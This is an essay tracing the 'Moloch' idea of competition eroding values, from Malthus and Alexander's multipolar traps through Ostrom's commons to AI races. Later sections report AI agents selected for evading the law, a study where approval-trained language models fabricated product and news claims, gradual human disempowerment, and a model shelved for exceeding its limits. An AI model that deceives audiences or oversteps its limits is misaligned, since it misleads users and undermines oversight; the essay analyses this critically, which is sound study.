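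Hanson replies to the objection that capitalism neglects the distant future by arguing that the law caused this neglect when it forbade foundations to reinvest all their income. If such foundations could grow without limit, he argues, their savings would push interest rates down to the economy's growth rate, and investors would then care about distant returns. But a foundation that always reinvests never spends anything on its founder's purpose, and one that starts to spend will grow more slowly than those that keep reinvesting everything.

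## Alexander's Moloch: competition as a general trap

Hanson came to fear that competition between cultures had grown too weak. Scott Alexander had earlier drawn the opposite fear from Hanson's dream time essay. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander agreed that the present was a brief respite, but he expected competition to return and destroy art, love, science and finally consciousness. He named this process Moloch, after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children.

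### From Leviticus to "Howl"

In Leviticus, God forbids the Israelites to give their children to Molech, on pain of death. In the second book of Kings, King Josiah defiles the place outside Jerusalem where people burned their sons and daughters. Scholars still disagree about whether Molech was a god. In 1935 Otto Eissfeldt argued from Carthaginian inscriptions that the word had originally meant a kind of sacrifice. Greek and Roman writers accused the Carthaginians of burning children too, which is probably why Alexander calls Moloch a Carthaginian demon.

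In 1864, Marx compared child labour to the sacrifice of children to Moloch, adding that the ancient rite took place perhaps once a year and did not single out the children of the poor. Bertrand Russell's "A Free Man's Worship" (1903) came closer to the argument about values. Russell used "the religion of Moloch" for any creed whose followers worship power and offer it what they love most, hoping to be spared. He saw the same attitude in people who based their morality on the struggle for survival and assumed that the survivors must be the best.

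The American poet Allen Ginsberg published "Howl" in 1956. In its second part, he asks what destroyed his friends' minds and blames Moloch, whose "mind is pure machinery" and whose "blood is running money". Ginsberg's Moloch includes prisons, armies and bombs as well as banks, but in "Footnote to Howl" he calls "the Angel in Moloch" holy. *Meditations on Mot*, a later dialogue about suffering, opens by quoting that passage.

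Alexander took the name from Ginsberg. He quoted Russell only on public opinion and said he knew very little about Marx, so the earlier uses of Moloch probably resemble his without having been sources for it. He thought capitalism was a large part of what Ginsberg meant, though not all of it. He asked who keeps the present arrangements going if everyone hates them, and he found the image useful because imagining society as a person with a will makes it obvious that society has none.

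### Three traps

In one version of the essay's opening, Alexander lists what he had been reading that month. Besides Ginsberg, he names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, and "On Gnon" by Nick Land, a British philosopher whose work had become central to an anti-democratic movement called neoreaction. Alexander wrote that all three writers seemed to be struggling to express the same idea.

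He called that idea the multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor gains by sacrificing a shared value and all end up worse off. "Multipolar" means that no single power is in charge. In ten of his fourteen examples, competition is so fierce that those who refuse the sacrifice fail or die. In the other four, such as scientific publishing, rivals waste resources because nobody can change the rules alone.

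One example begins with rats on an uninhabited island full of food, where they lounge about and compose works of art. They multiply to ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and after that some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Sects that limit their family size or save nuts for later disappear in the same way.

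Alexander didn't say how fast the sect would replace the artists. If the sect starts as 1% of the population and its members leave 5% more surviving young than the artists do, it will be half the population after about 94 generations. After about 283, fewer than 1 in 10,000 will be artists.

Another example comes from Alexander's earlier criticism of libertarianism. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on a lake. A farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700 a month. Then one farmer, Steve, switches his filter off. The table extends Alexander's figures.

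| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Each farmer earns $299 more with his filter off, whatever the others do, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste. Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone used one. Steve now wants a pact to use filters, and everyone signs it except a farmer called Mike. He earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the others start to switch off their filters too.

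The arms race has the same structure. Alexander estimates that large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence. If all of them halved their forces, each would be about as safe as before and have more money for schools and roads, but a country that did so alone would risk invasion.

Countries have sometimes done better than this suggests. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, partly because of treaties between the two countries that owned nearly all of them. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948. But world military spending has been rising again, so these successes have not removed the incentive to arm.

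### Two processes under one name

Alexander's summary of the traps combines two incompatible outcomes. He writes that competitors who refuse to sacrifice a value die out, and also that everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before. If the artistic rats starve, their relative position is much worse. If all the fish farmers switch off their filters, their relative positions are unchanged, but none of them has died out.

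The fish farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. This is a case of compulsion, because the players stay the same and their incentives make them behave badly. The rats' island is a case of replacement, because selection removes some of the players. The table sorts Alexander's ten more severe examples by the main process in each.

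| Example | Process | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Compulsion | Each prisoner betrays the other |
| Dollar auction | Compulsion | Losing bidders must also pay, so they bid more than a dollar for a dollar |
| Fish farms | Compulsion | Farmers switch off their filters |
| Rats | Replacement | Sects that make art die out |
| Sweatshops | Both | Owners cut wages or go bankrupt |
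| Two-income families | Compulsion | Couples take second jobs to bid for the same houses |
| Agriculture | Both | Hunter-gatherers take up farming or lose their land to farmers |
| Arms races | Mainly compulsion | States match their rivals' spending, and a few that do not are conquered |
| Cancer | Replacement | Cells that divide fastest outnumber the rest |
| Low-tax competition | Both | Governments cut taxes and regulations or lose power |

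Competition can pressure people to give up a value and then drive out those who refuse. When more than 700 fish farms have no filter, a farmer who keeps using his loses money every month and must eventually close.

Every fish farmer would gain from a law that made filters compulsory, just as the devout bakers would all welcome a Sunday closing law. The rats who gave up art have no reason to vote for its return, but they might vote to conserve nuts, since even greedy rats starve when the nuts run out. The rats' island therefore contains a prisoner's dilemma too.

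Alexander writes that the sacrificed value is "gone forever". That is plausible for the rats' art once no one who cares about it is left, but a farmer who has stopped using a filter can start using it again.

In most of Alexander's present-day examples, competition compels people to act against their values. His far-future forecasts are mainly about replacement, since he expects minds that can copy and edit themselves to outcompete minds that still care about art. The fish farms and the arms race therefore support those forecasts less than he suggests.

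### What holds competition back

If every competition were as harsh as the rats', people would have sunk to bare subsistence long ago. Alexander gave four reasons why they have not, and argued that technology would weaken all of them.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until they multiply and finish it. Alexander thought humanity was living in a similar period of plenty, which he identified with Hanson's dream time. If people could copy themselves, as uploads can in Hanson's scenarios, the population could grow fast enough to end that period.

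Physical limits also restrain competitors. A slaveholder who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Alexander relied on John Moes, who had written that many ancient slaveholders paid their slaves or let them buy their freedom because this was more profitable. Moes also thought slavery in the American South was probably inefficient. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in 1974 that Southern slavery was profitable and efficient, and economic historians now generally accept at least that it was profitable. If so, physical limits left room for a great deal of cruelty. Alexander expected these limits to weaken as owners acquired stimulants, tranquillizers and tracking devices, or replaced slaves with robots.

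Pregnancy and child-rearing impose another physical limit. Alexander discussed Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members aim for very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they started as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. That is correct if all the children stay, but the same supporters admitted that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace the two parents, so the movement would shrink unless it gained converts.

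Competitors may also have to please people to win. In Alexander's example, an Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept, but it has no such reason to protect a rare bird on its land. The protection for customers and workers can also fail. The plantation might use a pesticide that secretly makes its customers sick, or a baby boom might produce five applicants for each job. A robot that picked coffee more cheaply would remove the need for workers. Politicians similarly have to please voters, but Alexander feared that better propaganda would let them win votes without governing well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pesticide example in *Moloch Hasn't Won* to show how gloomy this line of thought can become.

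Technology can also help customers. *Moloch*, a blog post by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that better information makes a poisonous pesticide harder to hide. Companies can resist this, and several American states have passed laws against undercover filming on farms, though courts have struck some down. The post also distinguishes two kinds of competition. Competition may drive out sensible policies if a politician can make up for having none with a good enough appearance, but if he needs a minimum of both to win, some sensible policies will survive however intense the competition becomes.

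Alexander's remaining restraint is coordination, which he defines broadly as any agreement that people can enforce. A government can fine polluters, and students can shun classmates who cheat. Communications technology makes it easier to organize, but Alexander worried that people were also building anonymous markets that no government could control. Governments also face their own traps. Officials who want to cut subsidies to corporations may lose campaign donations and then their jobs.

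In general, Alexander argues that new technology creates new opportunities to trade a value for an advantage. But technology can also make such trades unnecessary, as contraception did for couples who once had to choose between sex and a small family. *Moloch* suggests that even some of the nightmares might turn out well with only a little coordination. If engineers could build workers from parts of uploaded minds without harming anyone, and those workers were not conscious, people could own them and live on the proceeds. That would work only if the owners kept control of the workers and the income reached everyone else.

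### Land and the walled garden

Nick Land accepted the process that Alexander wanted to defeat, and wanted people to comply with it. He called it "Gnon", from the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God". Land's reason, as Alexander describes it, was that societies that defy the laws of nature decline, and that ours defies them when it supports people who could not survive on their own or helps the poor in ways that encourage them to have children.

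Land also doubted that human values should limit the growth of intelligence, arguing that we have nothing better than intelligence to tell us what is right. He discussed whether Gandhi should take a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values, and thought refusing it would be self-defeating. Critics replied that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent.

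Alexander's answer was the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A brilliant machine might have no goal except making paper clips. If the thesis is right, the winner of a long competition could be extremely intelligent without caring about anything we would recognize as good. Alexander made a similar point about societies. If patriarchy helps a society win wars because women spend their lives bearing future soldiers, that would explain why patriarchy spread but would not give women a reason to accept it.

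Warg Franklin, another neoreactionary writer, wanted to control Gnon instead of obeying it. He proposed a society whose strong central authority would restrain markets, war, evolution and the spread of harmful ideas, even if only within its own borders. Alexander admired much of the analysis but thought those borders would not protect the society. Rivals outside would not accept the same restraints, so it could lose to them, join the competition, or spend a growing share of its wealth on defence.

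Alexander concluded that people needed "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". His Gardener is a superintelligence, a kind of singleton, whose job resembles that of the administrator in Huxley's colony. Bostrom's book had persuaded him that a machine able to design better machines might improve so quickly that no rival could catch up. If it optimized for human values, it could end the traps for good. He called the Gardener Elua, after a god of love in Jacqueline Carey's novels.

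Hurlock, a blogger who had attacked Franklin's plan as naive, also accused people like Alexander of wanting to rule the universe. Alexander accepted the charge, provided that the ruler was humanity or something that respected it. He thought it more arrogant to expect an indifferent process to spare us because we had obeyed it. This is a fair reply to Land and Hurlock, but it does not show that anyone can build the right Gardener. Alexander named a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal as one of the two ways in which everything could be lost.

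His comparison with monarchy shows that he wanted the Gardener to be free from competition. He described a king as someone who has already won every competition and so doesn't need to sacrifice anything, though he added that the king might turn out to be Stalin. Readers objected that real kings never stop competing, because they depend on generals and officials who can overthrow them. A superintelligence that controlled its own machines would not need such supporters, so it would be freer from competition than any king, but nobody could overthrow it if its values were wrong.

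### Partial altruism and shared pastures

Critics who thought people could do without a Gardener argued that Alexander had assumed everyone was selfish. He describes an imaginary country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who stops, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the rules, but nobody dares to be the first to break them. The critics answered that a family could agree over dinner not to kill one another for stopping, then bring in their friends.

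People cooperate more than the simple theory predicts. When the economists Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had women in a German prison play a prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated, compared with 37% of students. Even so, most players in either group could not count on their partner to cooperate.

A little altruism is not enough to save the lake. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers a total of $999, so he will leave it on only if he values a dollar of theirs at about 30 cents or more. One critic suggested that people need only be 95% selfish instead of 100%, but a farmer who valued his neighbours' dollars at 5 cents would count the damage as about $50 and pollute anyway. He would still have a strong motive to organize a pact. Raising everyone's income from nothing to $700 a month would be worth about $35,000 to him, on top of his own $700, so he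 might arrange meetings and draft rules.

Critics also proposed a contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed it, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. This removes the fear of signing alone, though a single farmer could still hold out for a bribe. The others can go ahead without him, because on Alexander's figures any group of more than 300 that commits to using filters makes a profit even if everyone else pollutes. With 500 members, each member earns $200 a month and each outsider $500. The members may resent the outsiders, but they earn more than they did when nobody had a filter.

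Elinor Ostrom studied such agreements in the field and collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. A herdsman could not easily cheat, because his neighbours knew how much hay he had. A local official imposed fines and kept part of the money, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. The village still had a working pasture more than four centuries later.

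Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions and made by the people who had to follow them, regular monitoring, and penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences. She also described failures, such as Bodrum in Turkey, where several kinds of fishermen competed for the same waters and never agreed on rules. Her cases prove that people can escape this kind of trap without an all-powerful ruler, but she did not choose them at random, so we cannot use them to estimate how often people succeed.

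They are less helpful against replacement. Törbel had to control who could use the pasture as well as how they used it. Under a 1483 agreement, outsiders who bought land in the village gained no rights to the commons. Late marriage, emigration and a high rate of celibacy kept the population down. A village can limit its herd this way as long as it has somewhere to send its surplus children and no neighbour strong enough to seize the pasture. Alexander intends his Gardener for a world where neither condition holds.

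## How Moloch spread after 2014

Alexander's essay ranged from rats on an island to a superintelligent ruler of the universe. Most people who later used the word "Moloch" meant something narrower, a competition that every competitor would prefer to avoid.

The website of a Harvard general education course, apparently from 2019, lists Alexander's essay with the subtitle "Multipolar traps and modern societal ills". The short description mentions prisoner's dilemmas and endless competition, but not selection or the Gardener.

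Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker on catastrophic risk, argues that win-lose competition will eventually destroy civilization because technology keeps making the contests more dangerous. He is close to Game B, a loose network that Jim Rutt and others started in about 2013 to look for ways of living that do not depend on rivalry. The network is slightly older than Alexander's essay, so it probably borrowed the name Moloch from him but not the idea. In 2023 Schmachtenberger discussed Moloch with Liv Boeree, a British poker champion who has explained the idea to larger audiences than most others have.

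### A race nobody wants

In March 2023, Boeree spoke about Moloch and beauty filters on the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). She gave a TED talk that October. In *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, a post announcing the talk, she treats Moloch as another name for the multipolar trap. In January 2024, she discussed "Moloch traps" with the cardiologist Eric Topol on his podcast, in the episode *Liv Boeree* (2024).

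She gave a fuller account in the Clearer Thinking episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). In her version of the legend, a cult obsessed with war sacrificed its children to Moloch in order to win. The passages about Molech in Leviticus and Kings don't mention this motive, but it suits her point that people give up what they love to win a narrow contest. She thinks competition is healthy when what rewards each player also benefits the group, and Molochian when it doesn't.

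Boeree's example of the Olympics shows how suspicion alone can spread bad behaviour. A runner may think each of her 30 opponents has only a 5% chance of doping. If the chances are independent, there is a 79% probability that at least one of them is cheating, so the runner can easily persuade herself that the race is already unfair. Boeree thought that better information, high penalties and a governing body would help, and that agreement gets harder as the number of competitors grows.

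Selection over generations has almost disappeared from this account. The same athletes, influencers and countries stay in the contest but are compelled to behave worse. Selection still appears briefly in her remark that some people regard dictatorship as the end point of a Molochian process, because the most ruthless seekers of power gain it fastest.

The idea is more hopeful without selection, because people who all dislike a race can agree to end it and don't need a Gardener. But this version covers fewer cases than Boeree claimed when she called Moloch arguably "the source" of the world's biggest problems. She described Amazon cattle farmers who clear forest because a neighbour will if they don't. Some of them may simply want the land, and a ban would leave those farmers worse off.

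Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used Moloch in 2023 to explain why companies were racing to build more powerful AI. The notes to a podcast episode he recorded that spring, *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development*, list Alexander's essay among the works mentioned. Tegmark had just organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. He told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

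The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) objected to this use of the word in a blog post asking why people who fear advanced AI avoid the subject of capitalism. He complained that Tegmark explained competition between capitalist firms with a "folkloric notion of Moloch" instead of political economy. Boeree thinks a villain with a name and a face helps to rally people. But Carrigan has a point, because someone who wants to slow the race needs to know who profits from it, who can dismiss a cautious chief executive, and which laws apply, and they can't learn any of this from the name.

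A researcher who commented on Boeree's post made a related criticism. Boeree had called for leaders willing to stop playing Moloch's game, and the researcher replied that such leaders might just get fired. The important factor is then how much they would lose by refusing, which is close to what Marx said about the good will of individual factory owners.

By 2025 writers could use "Moloch" with little explanation. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a summary of a podcast series about AI, lists "Moloch concept" as a gloss on game theory and coordination problems. In a talk that year, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used only the words "but Moloch" to explain why arms races continue.

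### Selection among AI systems

Researchers who applied the argument to AI returned to natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Companies will run many different systems, they will build new ones from old ones, and the systems that work best will spread. He expected the winners to be "selfish", meaning they would spread at people's expense, whether or not they intended to.

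Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when no one would notice. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Careful developers cannot prevent this by building decent agents, because less scrupulous agents will outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published later in 2023, restates the argument more briefly.

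Hendrycks thought this could happen very fast because many generations of AI might pass within minutes. If unscrupulous agents start as 1% of the total and each leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others do, they make up half the total after about 462 generations. That takes more than 11,000 years with human generations of 25 years, 15 months with a new generation every day, and less than eight hours with one every minute.

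The fastest of these figures is misleading, however. A company needs weeks or months to find out which agent earns more, and a court may need years to punish fraud. If a generation lasts a minute, something other than business success must decide which agents multiply.

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people do much of the selecting. Farmers bred wolves' descendants to be tame, and customers, insurers and regulators could likewise favour AI systems that obey the law. Hendrycks answers that competition will weaken their control. This is plausible where harm is hard to see, as with undetected fraud, but less so where the harm falls on the buyer. His definition of selfishness is also broad. It often includes an AI that takes over a person's job, even if the AI is honest and does exactly what its owner asks. Evidence that such systems are spreading therefore doesn't show that deceptive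 ones are spreading too.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something like this on a small scale. They trained two small language models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a language model wrote competing versions of a text. Another model played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to imitate the version most of them chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had the language model GPT-4o check texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for deception and other harmful content.

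With the second method, the trained models won 50.5% to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged before and after this training.

| Task | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
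| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The trained models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. In a pitch for a watch case, the trained model claimed the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

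Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from about 17 flagged posts per thousand to 48. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Each percentage is an average of three rounds of flagging, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if El and Zou retrained the models.

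The experiment also does not show that deception caused the success. Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.5% of their contests after training, yet the share that GPT-4o flagged rose by two fifths. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

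El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made Llama's pitches more attractive to people, but it covers one model and one task, and participants didn't have to buy anything.

Simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment never receive the product, so they can't discover that the case isn't silicone, return it, and write a bad review, as real customers can. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may penalize fabrications. Benjamin Franklin's tradesman stayed honest because people would deal with him again, and the experiment leaves out that incentive. It also has no rival firms that might copy the deception, expose it, or go bankrupt. The experiment shows that selecting for approval can make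 a model less truthful, but it can't show how a market would respond to such a model.

OpenAI's training service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train one of the company's models on it, but they met no such barrier for sales or social media. A supplier can therefore restrain people who train models through its service, but not those who download free models such as Qwen and Llama.

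### Losing power without losing values

Guive Assadi asked more broadly whether competition could lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. As a precedent, he gives the rise of agriculture, which spread because of competitive pressure, without any general decision to adopt it. He discussed this precedent further, along with Hanson's dream time, in the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*.

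The obvious reply is that early farmers could not foresee cities and taxes or consult people on other continents. Governments today can, to some extent, foresee the effects of a change and consult each other. Farming therefore shows that unchosen changes happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often people will fail to prevent one they can see coming.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people might lose control even if no AI system rebels. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending, which wages largely pay for, is about 70%. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and work.

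Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose to one that doesn't. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies can use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their incomes through politics. People might remain rich in absolute terms while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

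Alexander worried about a coffee plantation that no longer needs workers, and Kulveit and colleagues extend that worry to whole societies. In their account, people lose leverage, and with it the means to act on their values, though they could still value leisure, art and kindness as much as ever.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because people would still have votes and strikes for much of the transition, and could use them to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. That is possible, but they don't estimate how strong the effect is. Norway is a partial counterexample. Oil gave its government a large income that required few workers, and the country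 stayed democratic, though it was already a democracy when it found oil.

Carlsmith accepts that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive but argues that human values need not be. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't have to be a good fighter, because the guard does the fighting and the parent decides whom to protect. AI systems might similarly compete on behalf of people who no longer can. This requires people to keep control of the systems and of the property that pays for them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt will happen.

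### Which races people can stop

In his 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", Carlsmith criticized Alexander's essay for blurring the distinction between races that everyone would like to end and values with a built-in disadvantage. He expects people to end many of the races by agreement, and worries more about "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume.

One listener asked whether markets reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets give most to whoever has most to spend, so the result depends on what the wealthy want. He also conceded that he had chosen the locust by searching all possible values for ones that would beat ours, and that real competition may never produce it. Even if it did, a world of locusts would contain great intelligence, and perhaps consciousness, if every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious.

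The main objection to his argument is that defenders in space may have the advantage over attackers. A reader of the transcript put the chance of this at about 80%. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, not most of it. Both this estimate and the opposite view are guesses. Shulman's argument about patient colonists also supports the view that competition would do less damage, at least to values that people can postpone.

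Recent events at AI companies test Carlsmith's optimism about ordinary races. Boeree's TED talk had praised a safety policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, as a step towards competing over safety. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's report, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

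Anthropic had promised to stop but concluded that it should not do so alone, much as the Staffordshire potters had over child labour. The potters, however, asked for a law that would bind everyone. Anthropic's decision looks compelled, but the company still had some choice, since nobody has shown that a pause would have ruined it.

Seven months later, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

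Boeree's model allows for this agreement, because rivals suspect one another when they lack information, and evaluators supply some of it. A company that admits evaluators also gives up much less than it would in a pause, since it can continue at full speed. The agreement therefore doesn't yet show that rivals will give up an advantage. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace would be a harder test, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

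On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. The day before, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was shelving a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI thus gave up a planned release without a pact requiring it to, though a model that exceeds its instructions is also a risk to the company that sells it.

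## What counted as fitness in each version

A company that holds back a risky product gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, but it may keep its customers' trust. Whether caution is a handicap depends on whether revenue, market lead or trust decides which companies stay in business. Writers who argue that competition erodes values have used very different measures of success, and some have used none.

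| Version | What competes | What counts as fitness | What is lost or gained | Process | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798 | Hungry people | No measure needed | Benevolence lost | Compulsion | Each man supports his own children; from 1803, moral restraint |
| Darwin, 1871 | Tribes, and people within them | Surviving offspring; for tribes, victory and growth | Courage, loyalty and sympathy gained | Replacement, helped by praise and habit | Instruction and public opinion |
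| Huxley and Kropotkin, 1888–1902 | Colonists (Huxley); species and communities (Kropotkin) | Survival in existing conditions | Peace lost (Huxley); mutual aid gained (Kropotkin) | Compulsion (Huxley); replacement (Kropotkin) | Law and self-restraint (Huxley); free cooperation (Kropotkin) |
| Galton, Fisher and Hardin, 1869–1968 | Family lines | Number of descendants | Prudence, talent and conscience lost | Replacement | Selective breeding, family allowances, limits on births |
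| Marx and Weber, 1867–1905 | Firms | Capital and sales | Care for workers and leisure lost | Both | Laws that bind every employer (Marx) |
| Mill and Keynes, 1848 and 1930 | People earning a living | No measure needed | Leisure and better morals regained | Compulsion, which growth lifts | Wealth and population control |
| Hanson, 1990s | Uploads; space colonists | Copies that pay for themselves; speed of the frontier | Leisure, and every aim except expansion, lost | Replacement | Taxes on uploads; property rights in space |
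| Bostrom, 2004 | Uploads and mental modules | Copies and resources | Consciousness or enjoyment lost | Mainly replacement | A singleton |
| Hanson, since 2009 | Family lines, later whole cultures | Descendants; survival of the culture | Non-adaptive values lost | Replacement | Markets that reward long-term survival |
| Alexander, 2014 | Anything from rats to states | Offspring, profit, military strength or copies | Art, clean water, finally consciousness lost | Both | A superintelligent Gardener |

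Malthus, Mill and Keynes didn't need a measure of fitness because they argued that people behave worse when they are hungry or poor. That claim doesn't depend on whose family grows fastest, so counting births or bankruptcies can't test it.

The other writers measure fitness differently, so the same person can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A bankrupt mill owner has failed by Marx's measure even if he has ten children, and a rich man has failed by Galton's if he has none. Hanson's space colonists win by arriving first, not by founding the most colonies.

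Uploads are a special case because their copies have to pay for themselves, so in the long run their numbers and wealth rise together. This often isn't true of living people. When writing about uploads, Hanson and Bostrom could therefore switch fairly safely between numbers and wealth as measures of fitness.

### From offspring to replicators

A value can also spread separately from the people who hold it. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) argued that genes matter in evolution because they are replicators, things that get copied. The argument doesn't require replicators to be made of DNA. (His broadest definition of a replicator, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", comes from a 1982 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001).) Tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots also pass from person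 to person by imitation, and Dawkins called such things memes.

Dawkins's example of a meme that does well while its holders have no children is celibacy, which monasteries have long kept going by recruitment. If marriage takes up time a priest could spend influencing boys who have not yet chosen a career, celibate priests win more recruits than married ones, and celibacy spreads among priests. A meme can succeed without benefiting anyone, as the extra words in "for the sake of auld lang syne" do. In a later note, Dawkins observed that most people sing this version, although Robert Burns wrote "for auld lang syne". He suggested that the hissing "s" carries across a noisy room, so children who don't know the words pick up the wrong version.

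Dawkins concluded that anyone who explains a custom by its survival value must be clear about whose survival they mean. This matters for every row of the table that counts descendants. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) offers a candidate explanation for why families became small. If a successful career leaves less time for children, and people imitate those with successful careers, the habits of people with small families will spread. Galton's prudent couples could likewise have fewer children than others and still attract more imitators.

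The main objection to memes is that people often rebuild ideas instead of copying them. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes writes the word correctly because she already knows how to spell it. If she were copying, the error would pass into her notes and on to anyone who borrowed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes a cook who tastes a dal and makes a very similar one at home. He can do this without seeing the recipe because he knows the cuisine well.

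Dawkins admitted that his case was weak on the accuracy of copying, since he had himself reworked another biologist's ideas while passing them on. The objection also concerns the direction of such changes. When learners share a background or psychology, they tend to change an idea towards the same form, which Claidière and colleagues call an attractor. An idea can then stay stable for centuries even though hardly anyone copies it exactly.

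A value that people readily rebuild, such as fairness in sharing food, might return after its last holders had gone. Alexander's claim that a sacrificed value is gone forever would then be wrong for that value. But a value that goes against people's inclinations could fade without competition, because each generation of learners would soften it a little. Experimenters have produced such drift in the laboratory by having each participant retell a story to the next. Each teller has exactly one successor, so no version can outcompete another, yet Nettle reports that the stories change a great deal and in consistent directions.

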